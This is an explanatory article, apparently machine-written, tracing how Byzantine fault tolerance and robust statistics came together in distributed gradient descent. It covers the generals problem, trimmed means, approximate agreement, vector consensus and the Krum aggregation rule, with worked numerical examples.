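# How Byzantine fault tolerance and robust statistics merged in distributed gradient descent around 2017

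## Distributed gradient descent, Byzantine faults and robust estimators

Byzantine-robust distributed learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with training one model on many computers when some of them may send wrong results, by accident or on purpose. In the standard training procedure, a central server averages the gradients that the other computers send to it. The field took shape in 2017 and 2018, when three research groups replaced this average with a selection rule named Krum, the geometric median of means, or the median or trimmed mean of each gradient component. They took their assumptions about faulty computers from the Byzantine generals problem, which computer scientists posed around 1980. Most of the replacement rules came from robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data are bad.

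### One round of training

A model here is a function with d adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a data point, and training searches for parameters that make the average loss small. The gradient of the loss is a list of d numbers, one for each parameter, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, computes a new gradient and repeats.

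For large models and datasets one machine is too slow. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the paper that introduced Krum, cite a report that Google was using 16,000 processors to train an image classifier by 2012. The usual arrangement has one server and n workers. At the start of round t the server broadcasts the current parameters wₜ to every worker. Worker i computes a gradient gᵢ on its own data and sends it back. The server then averages what it has received and takes the step:

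wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

Here γ is the step size, and the next round begins with the broadcast of wₜ₊₁. The work that merged the two fields concerns the fraction on the right. Any function that turns n gradients into one can replace it, and such a function is called an aggregation rule.

A paper's guarantees depend on which of two versions of the gradient computation its workers use. In stochastic gradient descent, the version Blanchard and colleagues use, each worker draws a new small random sample of data (a mini-batch) every round and computes the gradient on that sample alone. In each round, the gradients of the honest workers (those that follow the protocol) are then independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient. A larger mini-batch reduces the spread of these draws, since averaging over b data points divides the standard deviation by √b.

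*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the rules that work component by component, uses full local gradients instead. Each worker holds a fixed set of s data points and computes the average gradient over all of them in every round. The only randomness is in which data points each worker receives, so errors repeat. If a worker's s points give a gradient slightly too large at some setting of the parameters, they will do so again whenever training returns to that setting. The analysis is also harder because, after the first round, the parameters depend on the same data used to compute the gradients. Yin and colleagues therefore prove bounds that hold for all parameter settings at once. Fixing the data also lets them ask how accurate the final model can be with only n·s data points to learn from, a question that does not arise when workers can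 draw fresh samples forever.

With thousands of machines, some will misbehave. Yin and colleagues list crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable communication channels as causes. They also discuss federated learning, where the workers are data owners' phones and personal computers and coordinated attacks become a realistic worry.

### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists classify faults by how badly a component can behave. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds. A component that crashes loses its internal state, one with an omission fault fails to respond to some inputs, and one with a timing fault responds too early or too late. A Byzantine fault can be any behaviour, including the other three kinds. An algorithm that tolerates f Byzantine components therefore also tolerates f crashed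 ones, and nobody has to identify which kind of fault occurred.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, consider a redundant system in which several processors read the same clock or sensor, get slightly different values, and must settle on one. If all the processors work, they can exchange readings and each compute the average. But a faulty processor can send different values to different processors, which then calculate different averages. Pease and colleagues look for a procedure that gives every working processor the same list of n values, with the correct entry for each working processor. The entries for faulty processors can be wrong, as long as all working processors hold the same ones. Each working processor can then apply whatever averaging or filtering function the application needs, and the answers will agree.

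They proved that, when messages carry no signatures, such a procedure exists if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the total number of processors and f is the number of faulty ones.

Two years later the same three researchers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). The generals of an army are camped around a city and communicate by messenger, but some are traitors who may do anything. In the core problem, one commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that he first made the generals Albanian, until a colleague pointed out that real Albanians might read it. In a note on the 1980 paper, he says that people often credit him unfairly with inventing the problem. Engineers at his institute,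 SRI, had formulated it before he arrived, while working on a fault-tolerant computer called SIFT.

The bound of 3f + 1 follows from the case of three generals and one traitor. In one scenario, a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander and attack. In a second scenario, the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as before, so he must again attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the commander's order to him and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things, and no rule can prevent this because neither can tell who is lying.

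Larger armies reduce to this case. If some algorithm let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of that army and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of each other still need more than two thirds of their number to be loyal.

With a fourth general, the loyal generals can agree despite one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard from the commander, then takes the majority of the three reports he has. If the commander is loyal, at most one of the three reports is false, so the majority is right. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are honest, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same verdict, even if it is a default such as "retreat". For f traitors, the procedure takes f + 1 rounds of messages.

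All of this depends on traitors being able to misreport what others said. If every general signs his messages and nobody can forge a signature, a commander who sends two different orders can be proven a traitor by his own signatures, and Lamport and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any number of traitors. Lamport's note on the 1980 paper gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed with signatures. This stricter requirement presumably ensures an honest majority in any vote that follows the agreement.

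### What a trusted server changes

In distributed training without a server, each worker would keep its own copy of the model and apply the gradients it receives. A Byzantine worker could send a gradient of +10 to half of the other workers and −10 to the rest, and the copies would drift apart. This is the 1980 agreement problem with gradients in place of clock readings, and solving it with f Byzantine workers would require more than 3f workers in total.

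With a central server, each worker sends one message to one recipient, so it cannot send conflicting messages to different recipients. The server broadcasts the parameters, so all honest workers start the next round from the same values. If the server is assumed to be reliable, the workers need no separate protocol to reach agreement.

Lamport and colleagues had already divided the generals' task into getting identical information to every general and combining that information into a decision by a robust method. They suggested a majority vote for choosing between attack and retreat, and mentioned the median as one way to reduce several reports to one within their algorithms. They spent little effort on the combining step because their difficulty was getting the same information to everyone. In distributed learning with a trusted server, the inputs all arrive at one place, so the difficulty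 is combining them robustly.

State machine replication, the classical technique for tolerating Byzantine faults, could not protect the workers directly. In this technique, every machine performs the same computation so that a vote can expose a wrong result. Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways to apply it. The workers could agree on a sample of data and all compute the gradient on it, but then each one does the whole job, which defeats the purpose of distributing the work. Or they could agree on which update to apply, but a Byzantine worker may have proposed that update, and the others cannot check it against real data without redoing the computation. The main reason so little of the agreement literature carried over seems to be that honest workers in this setting are supposed to send different gradients, so disagreement is not a sign of a fault.

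The fault model did carry over. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, Byzantine workers know the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other workers propose, and they can collaborate. In Yin and colleagues' model, they may have complete knowledge of the system and can collude. A small convention for missing messages also carried over. Lamport and colleagues treat a missing order as "retreat", and Blanchard and colleagues treat a missing gradient as the zero vector.

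The limit on the number of traitors also changes, from n > 3f to n > 2f, because the server needs an honest majority. If half of the workers report gradients near 0 and the other half report gradients near 10, no rule can determine which half is honest. Statisticians had been working for decades on how to exploit an honest majority.

### Estimates that survive bad values

Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, credits the American statistician John Tukey with being the first to see the underlying problem clearly. In a 1960 paper, Tukey showed that some standard procedures are extremely sensitive to small departures from their assumptions. He found that even departures that are barely detectable or undetectable could have large effects, and these worried him more than wild data, which an analyst will notice.

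Peter Huber turned this into a model in 1964. An analyst believes that observations come from a distribution F₀, in his case a normal one. In truth they come from

F = (1 − ε) · F₀ + ε · H

where ε is a small fraction and H is a distribution about which the analyst knows nothing. Each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from H. Po-Ling Loh, in lecture notes on the subject, gives the short calculation that condemns the mean. If F₀ has mean zero, then the mean of F is ε times the mean of H. Since H can be anything, the error can be as large as one likes, and collecting more data does not shrink it. Huber's own remedy was a compromise between the mean and the median. It penalises small deviations by their squares, as the mean does, and large ones only in proportion to their size.

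Contamination in Huber's model is milder than a Byzantine fault. The bad observations are independent of each other and of the good ones, whereas a Byzantine worker may see the honest gradients before choosing its own and may coordinate with other Byzantine workers. An estimator that does well under contamination may therefore fail against Byzantine workers, although the same estimators are the natural ones to try.

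Two of them need only a sorted list. Write the values in order as x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎. The median is the middle one:

median = x₍ₘ₎ with m = (n + 1)/2

if n is odd, and the midpoint of the two middle values if n is even. The trimmed mean drops the k smallest and the k largest values and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎) / (n − 2k)

With k = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and with k as large as it can be it becomes the median.

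In a simple example, seven workers train a model with a single parameter, so each gradient is one number. Five honest workers send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4, whose mean is 1.03. Two Byzantine workers both send 10. The mean of all seven values is 3.59, more than three times the honest mean. The median is the fourth value in order, 1.15. The trimmed mean drops two values at each end and averages 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4 to get 1.18. The table adds some variations. In its second-to-last row, the worker that sent 1.4 is also Byzantine, and in the last row, so is the worker that sent 1.15.

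| Values the server uses | Mean | Trimmed mean (k = 2) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five honest values alone | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five honest, two Byzantine at 10 | 3.59 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Five honest, two Byzantine at 1,000,000 | 285,715 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Four honest, three Byzantine at 10 | 4.82 | 4.05 | 1.15 |
| Three honest, four Byzantine at 10 | 6.09 | 7.00 | 10.00 |

Raising the false value from 10 to a million does not change the median or the trimmed mean, because extreme values affect both only through their order. Blanchard and colleagues note that the median lies between values proposed by honest workers as long as n > 2f. The trimmed mean has a similar property when k is at least f, because at most f values can exceed the largest honest one and trimming removes them all. The same holds at the low end. In the fourth row, trimming can remove only two of the three Byzantine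 values, so the third enters the average.

The two Byzantine workers still moved the median from 1.00 to 1.15. They would have moved it just as far by both sending 1.4, a value that an honest worker also sent.

### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the fraction of bad values at which it collapses. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined it for large-sample theory. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the finite-sample version to work by David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. In that version, it is the smallest fraction k/n such that replacing k of the n values in the worst possible way can push the estimate arbitrarily far. This worst case covers an adversary who sees all the data, so the definition is much closer to the Byzantine setting than Huber's contamination model is.

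The breakdown point of the mean is 1/n, because one bad value is enough to break it. For a trimmed mean it is (k + 1)/n, which is 3/7 in the example. For the median, Davies and Gather give ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, which is 4/7 in the example. Each column of the table goes wrong at the row that matches its breakdown point.

They also prove that no translation-equivariant estimator does better than the median here. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding a to every value adds a to the estimate. Shifting half of an even number of values x₁, …, xₙ by a gives a sample that differs from the original in n/2 places. Subtracting a from every value in this new sample restores the shifted half and moves the other half, so the result also differs from the original in n/2 places. By equivariance, the estimates for the two altered samples differ by a. They cannot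 both stay near the original estimate as a grows without limit, so replacing half of the values is always enough for breakdown. The server that faces one group of values near 0 and another near 10 is in the same position.

The equivariance condition excludes a class of useless rules. Yin and colleagues point out that a server which always outputs zero, whatever the workers send, is immune to Byzantine failures but learns nothing. Such a server never breaks down, but the condition excludes it because it violates equivariance.

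A high breakdown point also guarantees only that the error is finite, and the error may still be large. Huber complained that people had come to exaggerate the breakdown point's importance, and called uncritical insistence on one close to 50% "just as foolish" as uncritical use of a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5%. Training repeats the aggregation over many rounds, so a modest error that is always in the same direction could matter a good deal.

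### From numbers to vectors

Gradients have d components, and vectors have no natural order from smallest to largest. One solution is to work coordinate-wise, taking the median or trimmed mean of each component separately. Yin and colleagues define their rules this way, trimming a fraction β of the workers' values at each end, so that k = βn.

The geometric median treats the vector as a whole. It is the point y with the smallest total distance to the given points:

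geometric median = the y that minimises ‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances instead, and the squares are what ruin it. One can picture each point pulling y towards itself. Under squared distance the pull grows with distance, so a point a million units away pulls a million times as hard as a point one unit away. Under plain distance every point pulls with the same strength, however far off it is. Suppose y drifted a long way from the honest gradients. All n − f honest pulls would then point in nearly the same direction, back towards the honest cluster, and f Byzantine pulls could not hold out against them when f is less than n/2. Davies and Gather confirm that the geometric median reaches the maximum breakdown point of 1/2. In one dimension it is simply the median, since the pulls balance where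 equally many points lie on either side.

In more than one dimension, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median can differ considerably. The coordinate-wise median depends on how the axes are rotated, unlike the geometric median. Davies and Gather note, however, that statisticians tend to find the geometric median unsatisfactory because it does not transform with the data under more general linear changes of coordinates, such as stretching one axis. Suppose three honest workers send the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the mean. Each coordinate has two zeros and a one, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the server would take no step.

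## Trimmed averages in fault-tolerant computing before 2017

The trimmed mean entered distributed computing more than thirty years before Krum. In the early 1980s, computer scientists working on Byzantine faults found that machines without a central server could agree on nearly equal numbers by discarding the most extreme reports. They soon used the same method to synchronize clocks, and in 2015 Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya applied it to gradients.

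### Approximate agreement

The procedures of Pease, Shostak and Lamport give every honest machine exactly the same list of values. For a clock or a sensor reading, nearly the same value is often good enough. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, therefore posed a looser problem. Each of n processes (the usual word in this literature for the machines taking part) starts with a real number, and the honest ones must finish with numbers that meet two conditions:

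- Agreement: any two honest final values differ by at most ε, a tolerance that the designer chooses.
- Validity: every honest final value lies between the smallest and the largest honest starting value.

In each round of their algorithm, every process sends its current value to all processes, including itself, and collects n values. It discards the f largest and the f smallest, averages some or all of the rest, and adopts the result as its new value. When f = 1, it averages all of the rest, so the new value is an ordinary trimmed mean.

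In an example with four processes, three are honest and hold the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The fourth is Byzantine and reports −5 to the first two and 9 to the third.

| Honest process | Values received, in order | Values kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (holds 0) | −5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second (holds 0.5) | −5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Third (holds 1) | 0, 0.5, 1, 9 | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 |

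The range of the honest values has shrunk from 1 to 0.5. Plain averages would have moved the first two processes to −0.875 and the third to 2.625, widening the range to 3.5.

The halving does not depend on which false values the Byzantine processes send. In any round, two honest processes receive the same n − f honest values, so their lists can differ only in the f entries from Byzantine processes. Trimming keeps both results inside the honest range, and the shared entries bring them closer together. With three processes, the lists share too few entries. If the two honest processes hold 0 and 1, the Byzantine one can send −5 to the first, which then keeps only 0, and 9 to the second, which keeps only 1. If it does this every round, neither value ever changes. The old bound of n ≥ 3f + 1 therefore applies here too, and Dolev and colleagues note that no other algorithm can work with fewer processes.

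For f greater than 1, the rule departs from the statistician's trimmed mean. After trimming, each process averages the smallest remaining value and every f-th value after it, and ignores those in between. Suppose n = 7 and f = 2, with honest values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. A process that receives two very low false values is left with 0, 0 and 0 after trimming. One that receives two very high false values is left with 0, 1 and 1. Ordinary trimmed means would be 0 and 2/3, but averaging only the first and third values gives 0 and 1/2. In general, each round divides the honest range by at least

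c = ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1

which is 2 for four processes with one fault and 8 for ten processes with one fault. Dolev and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a better factor in a single round if it is "cautious", meaning that its output always lies within the honest range whatever the f Byzantine values are.

Each process also has to decide when to stop, and a Byzantine process can delay that decision. A process calculates how many divisions by c will bring the range of the values it received in the first round below ε. If ε is 0.01 in the example, seven rounds are enough for the honest values. But the −5 gives the first process a range of 6, so it calculates that it needs ten. A report of minus one million would have raised that to 27. Dolev and colleagues list this as an undesirable property of their algorithms, since the delay can be arbitrarily long.

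Approximate agreement is most useful in asynchronous systems, where messages can take any length of time and a slow process is indistinguishable from a crashed one. Exact agreement with guaranteed termination is impossible in these systems, even with a single crash, but approximate agreement can still be reached. Each process waits for n − f values, trims f from each end and averages every 2f-th value of the rest, because two lists can now differ in 2f entries. This version needs n ≥ 5f + 1. Later researchers reduced the requirement to n ≥ 3f + 1 with a more complex algorithm.

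Nothing in this work suggests that it drew on robust statistics. All twelve references in the 1986 paper are to work on distributed computing, and its proofs rely on counting how many entries two lists can have in common. The aims also differed. A statistician trims to estimate some true value behind the data, whereas in approximate agreement the starting values need not be measurements of anything. In the example, the honest values converge to 0.25 if the Byzantine process repeats its two false values in every round, and to 0.75 if it swaps them. Both outcomes are valid, although the honest starting values have a mean of 0.5.

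### Keeping clocks together

Dolev and colleagues had clocks in mind as one use. In *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport and Melliar-Smith (1985) call a broken clock "two-faced" if it shows different times to different readers.

Jennifer Lundelius adapted the trimming rule in her 1984 master's thesis, *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System*, which Lynch supervised. She later published as Jennifer Welch, and the journal version of the algorithm, by Welch and Lynch, appeared in 1988. At the start of each round, every honest process broadcasts its clock value and waits long enough to hear from all the other honest processes. It uses the arrival times to work out how far its clock is from each of the others. It discards the f highest and f lowest values and uses the midpoint between the largest and smallest that remain to correct its clock. With four processes and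 one fault, only two values remain, so the midpoint is the same as the trimmed mean in the worked example. The algorithm tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the processes.

Each round roughly halves the distance between the clocks, but they never agree exactly, because they drift between rounds and a process does not know precisely how long a message took to arrive. If delivery takes a known time plus or minus ε, Lundelius's algorithm keeps the clocks within about 4ε of each other. She also proves that no algorithm for n processes can do better than 2ε(1 − 1/n), even with perfect clocks and no faults. For four processes and an ε of one millisecond, these bounds are about 4 and 1.5 milliseconds.

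Other clock synchronization algorithms used estimators that would later return in machine learning. In one of Lamport and Melliar-Smith's algorithms, each process averages only the clock values that are not too different from its own. In two others, the processes first run a Byzantine agreement protocol so that they all hold the same list, and then take its median. The number of messages in the median versions grows exponentially with the number of faults. Lundelius and Lynch (1984), in *A New Fault-Tolerant Algorithm for Clock Synchronization*, show that a small change to their algorithm lets a repaired process rejoin.

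Clock synchronisation, like training, repeatedly computes a robust average on slightly different inputs. But honest clocks start each round close together because they have just been corrected, so a Byzantine process can mislead them only slightly. In training, honest workers compute new gradients every round, and these differ enough from one another that a Byzantine worker can exploit the spread each time.

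### Agreement on vectors

In 2013, Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy extended approximate agreement from numbers to vectors, as did Vaidya and Vijay Garg. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example in which the obvious method, running the scalar procedure on each coordinate separately, fails. Three honest processes hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth process is Byzantine. The processes may settle on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), because 1/6 lies within the range of honest values in each coordinate. This result is not a valid list of probabilities, as the honest vectors are, because it adds up to 1/2 instead of 1.

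Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The hull of three points in a plane is the filled triangle between them. If every honest vector satisfies a convex constraint, as these probability vectors do, the result will too.

This stronger condition needs many more processes. Suppose that one process may be Byzantine. Since nobody knows which one, the result must lie in the hull of the remaining vectors whichever process one leaves out. With three vectors at the corners of a triangle, leaving out each corner in turn gives the three sides, and no point lies on all three. In three dimensions, four vectors form a pyramid whose four faces likewise have no point in common. In d dimensions, d + 1 vectors are never enough in the worst case. For f faults in a synchronous system, Vaidya and Garg prove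 that exact agreement is possible if and only if

n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

The proof that this number is enough uses a theorem of Helge Tverberg, which states that any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be divided into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls all share a point. Removing any f points affects at most f groups, so at least one group stays whole and its hull still contains the shared point. That point is therefore safe whichever f processes are Byzantine. In asynchronous systems the requirement rises to n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1, a condition that *Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs* (2019) credits to Mendes and his co-authors.

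For a model with a million parameters and a single Byzantine worker, the synchronous formula requires 1,000,002 workers. A trusted server would not reduce this number, because the argument about triangles and pyramids depends only on the vectors, not on the network. In one dimension, (d + 1)f + 1 equals 2f + 1, the number of workers a server needs anyway for an honest majority. In higher dimensions, a server with only a bare honest majority cannot guarantee that its output lies in the convex hull of the honest gradients.

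Computation is another obstacle. Vaidya and Garg find a safe point with a linear program that has a separate block of constraints for every way of leaving out f vectors. With d = 3, f = 10 and the minimum of 41 processes, the program has about 1.1 billion blocks.

Blanchard and colleagues gave two reasons for not building Krum on this work. They read the earlier results as assuming that at least f + 1 honest workers propose the same vector, which would require a lot of duplicated computation. More importantly, they put the local computation in Mendes and Herlihy's method at O(nᵈ), which grows exponentially with the dimension d. They found this reasonable for robots meeting in two or three dimensions, but cited a model with 160 billion parameters. Their short conference version, *Brief Announcement Byzantine Tolerant Machine Learning*, calls this much computation prohibitive and contrasts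 it with Krum's, which grows only linearly in d.

Neither reason rules out vector agreement in general. Vaidya and Garg let every honest process start with a different vector. For any fixed f, the size of their linear program is polynomial in n and d, so the exponential growth in d is specific to the method that Blanchard and colleagues cite. The required number of workers seems the more basic objection, since faster computation would not reduce it. Later researchers avoided this requirement by changing the problem. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) requires only n > 3f and polynomial computation per round, but it assumes that processes can check whether a proposed value is acceptable, which a server cannot easily do for a gradient.

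### Agents with different cost functions

Su and Vaidya's work came closest to the 2017 papers. They considered n agents that communicate directly with each other, without a server. Agent i has its own cost function hᵢ(x), where x is a single number, and ideally the honest agents would all output the x that minimises the average of their costs. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) credits Su and Vaidya with the first formal statement of this problem under Byzantine faults.

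The first part of Su and Vaidya (2015), *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, assumes a synchronous network in which every agent can reach every other. Each cost function must be convex (bowl-shaped, possibly with a flat bottom), have a continuous derivative, and reach its minimum on a non-empty, closed and bounded set of points. The number of agents must satisfy n > 3f because the problem includes Byzantine agreement as a special case, in which an agent can vote for the value a by using the cost (x − a)².

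Their first theorem is that no algorithm can always minimise the honest average if even one agent may be Byzantine. Suppose four agents announce the costs (x − 0)², (x − 1)², (x − 2)² and (x − 5)², and all of them then follow the protocol. If the agent that announced 5 made up its cost function, the honest average is smallest at x = 1. If the agent that announced 0 made up its function instead, the honest average is smallest at x = 8/3. The messages are the same in both cases, so the honest agents must output the same number, which will be wrong in at least one of them. They cannot detect the lie, because honest agents may have any cost functions.

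Su and Vaidya therefore settle for a weighted average. The output must minimise

Σ αᵢ hᵢ(x), summed over the honest agents, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

This condition alone would allow one honest agent to have all the weight, so they also ask how many honest agents can be guaranteed a substantial share. If there are h honest agents, no algorithm can guarantee non-zero weights for more than h − f of them. Su and Vaidya give algorithms that reach this limit and guarantee each of those h − f agents a weight above 1/(2(h − f)). With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, at least four of the seven honest agents have weights above 1/8, and the other three may have no influence on the result.

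Their first algorithm achieves this by trimming gradients. Every agent sends its whole cost function to all the others through a Byzantine broadcast protocol, so all honest agents hold the same n functions. For any x, an agent can then compute the n derivatives, drop the f largest and the f smallest, and add up the rest. It outputs an x at which this sum is zero. Such an x always exists when n > 3f, because as x grows, the trimmed sum changes continuously, never decreases, and goes from negative or zero to positive or zero.

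In the example with four agents, the derivatives at x = 1.5 are 3, 1, −1 and −7. Dropping 3 and −7 leaves 1 and −1, which cancel, so the output is 1.5. If the agent that announced 5 is Byzantine, this output minimises the weighted sum of the honest agents' costs with weights 0, 1/2 and 1/2. If the agent that announced 0 is Byzantine, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The guarantee holds in both cases, although the algorithm does not identify the Byzantine agent.

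Trimming works here for the same reason as in approximate agreement. Any Byzantine derivative left after trimming must lie between the derivatives of honest agents, so it can be rewritten as a weighted average of theirs, leaving only honest cost functions in the sum. This substitution requires x to be a single number. A vector can lie between honest values in every coordinate and still be outside their convex hull, as Vaidya and Garg's example with probabilities showed.

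Su and Vaidya acknowledge that their first algorithm is not necessarily practical, since it sends complete functions over the network. A few months later, their *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) presented an iterative version in which each agent does only local computation and sends one message per iteration. They proposed applying it to large-scale distributed machine learning, where malicious managers of local data might tamper with that data. Blanchard and colleagues called the 2016 conference version of the iterative work an important step towards Byzantine-tolerant machine learning, but pointed out that it assumes bounded gradients and covers only one parameter. A second 2016 paper by Su and Vaidya handled several dimensions, but only for choosing among a finite set of possible states of the world, whereas gradient descent has continuous parameters.

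A less visible difference is that Su and Vaidya's honest agents can have entirely different cost functions, whereas the honest workers in Blanchard and colleagues' paper draw their data from one distribution and so minimise the same expected cost. Su and Vaidya had already studied agents with related costs in the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, where each agent's cost is a mixture of k shared functions. They proposed a simpler algorithm for cases where the minima of those functions overlap enough. In *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, Gupta and Vaidya (2020) later proved that exact minimisation of the honest agents' total cost is possible if and only if their costs have a property they call minimal redundancy, which roughly means that any sufficiently large group of honest agents has the same minimum as all of them together. Agents with identical costs satisfy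 this automatically, so the impossibility result of 2015 does not apply to them.

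## Krum: choosing the gradient closest to its neighbours

In Blanchard and colleagues' model, every honest worker sends the server an unbiased estimate of the same true gradient g, but f of the n vectors it receives may be arbitrary. State machine replication would mean repeating the honest workers' computation, so the server can only compare the vectors with each other.

### One Byzantine worker controls any weighted sum

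Averaging belongs to a family of rules that multiply each gradient by a fixed non-zero weight and add up the results:

F = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ

For the average, every weight λᵢ is 1/n. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker can make any such rule output any vector U. If worker n is the Byzantine one, it sends

gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The server multiplies this by λₙ and adds the honest terms, which cancel, leaving U.

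The five honest workers of the earlier example send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.4, which add up to 5.15. If a Byzantine worker joins them and sends −11.15, the total becomes −6 and the average becomes −1, so the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Giving this worker a smaller weight would not help, because it could send a more negative number. A weight of zero would stop it, but the Byzantine worker's identity is unknown.

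The Byzantine worker must know what the others sent to make the average exactly equal to its target U, and the fault model allows this. Without that knowledge, it could still ruin the average by sending a very large vector.

### Two colluders defeat the obvious repair

The server could instead choose the received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this rule tolerates one Byzantine worker but not two. For any point, the sum of squared distances to n vectors equals n times its squared distance from their mean, plus a constant, so the rule selects the received vector nearest to the mean. One Byzantine worker can move the mean far from the correct workers' vectors, and a second can send the new mean, which the rule then selects.

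In the example, the first Byzantine worker again sends −11.15, so the mean of six values is −1. The second sends −1, which leaves the mean of all seven at −1. The server selects −1 because its sum of squared distances is about 123.9, while the lowest sum among the honest values is 144.1, for 0.7. With more Byzantine workers, f − 1 of them can move the mean together.

This attack depends on the server squaring the distances. If the server added up plain distances, it would select 0.9, the median of the seven values. Blanchard and colleagues' introduction describes the defeated rule using plain distances, but their argument about the mean does not apply to that version.

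They also considered checking every group of n − f vectors and choosing the one with the smallest diameter, which is the distance between a group's two most distant members. Far-away vectors cannot influence this choice, but the number of groups grows exponentially. With 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, there are 38,760 groups, and with 100 workers, 30 of them Byzantine, there are about 3 × 10²⁵.

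### The Krum score

Krum combines the two ideas by measuring squared distances only to a vector's nearest neighbours. For each worker i, the server computes

score(i) = the sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 vectors gⱼ closest to gᵢ

Krum then outputs the vector with the lowest score, breaking ties in favour of the worker with the smallest identifier. It is named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

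With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, each score covers three neighbours. If both Byzantine workers send 10, the scores are as follows.

| Value sent | Three nearest other values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.15 | 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.2025 = 0.3325 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.15 | 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.0625 = 0.1125 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.15, 0.7 | 0.01 + 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1225 |
| 1.15 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.0225 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.1475 |
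| 1.4 | 1.15, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.0625 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.4725 |
| 10 (sent twice) | 10, 1.4, 1.15 | 0 + 73.96 + 78.3225 = 152.2825 |

Krum outputs 0.9, which is 0.13 below the honest mean of 1.03. Each Byzantine value has another Byzantine value at distance zero, but Krum scores each value by its distances to its three nearest neighbours, and the other two are honest values far away.

The Byzantine workers do better by sending 1.4, the same value as one honest worker. Each of the three copies of 1.4 then scores only 0.0625, and Krum outputs 1.4. The same attack moves the median only to 1.15.

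Krum takes less computation than searching through groups. The server computes the distance between every pair of vectors and sorts each worker's distances, which takes time O(n²·(d + log n)). With 20 workers and a million parameters, the server has to add up 190 million squared differences across 190 pairs, while averaging would take about 20 million additions.

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which means at least 2f + 3 workers, two more than the minimum for an honest majority. For f = 2, the minimum is seven workers. At most f of a vector's n − f − 2 neighbours can be Byzantine, and the condition ensures that at least one is honest.

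### A guarantee about direction

For gradient descent to make progress, the server's output does not have to equal g, but it should point in roughly the same direction. Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a property that they call (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, where α is an angle of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees. An aggregation rule with output F has the property if two conditions hold whatever the f Byzantine vectors are, even if they depend on the honest ones:

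- (i) ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0
- (ii) for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of the same kind of averages for an honest gradient, with powers that add up to r.

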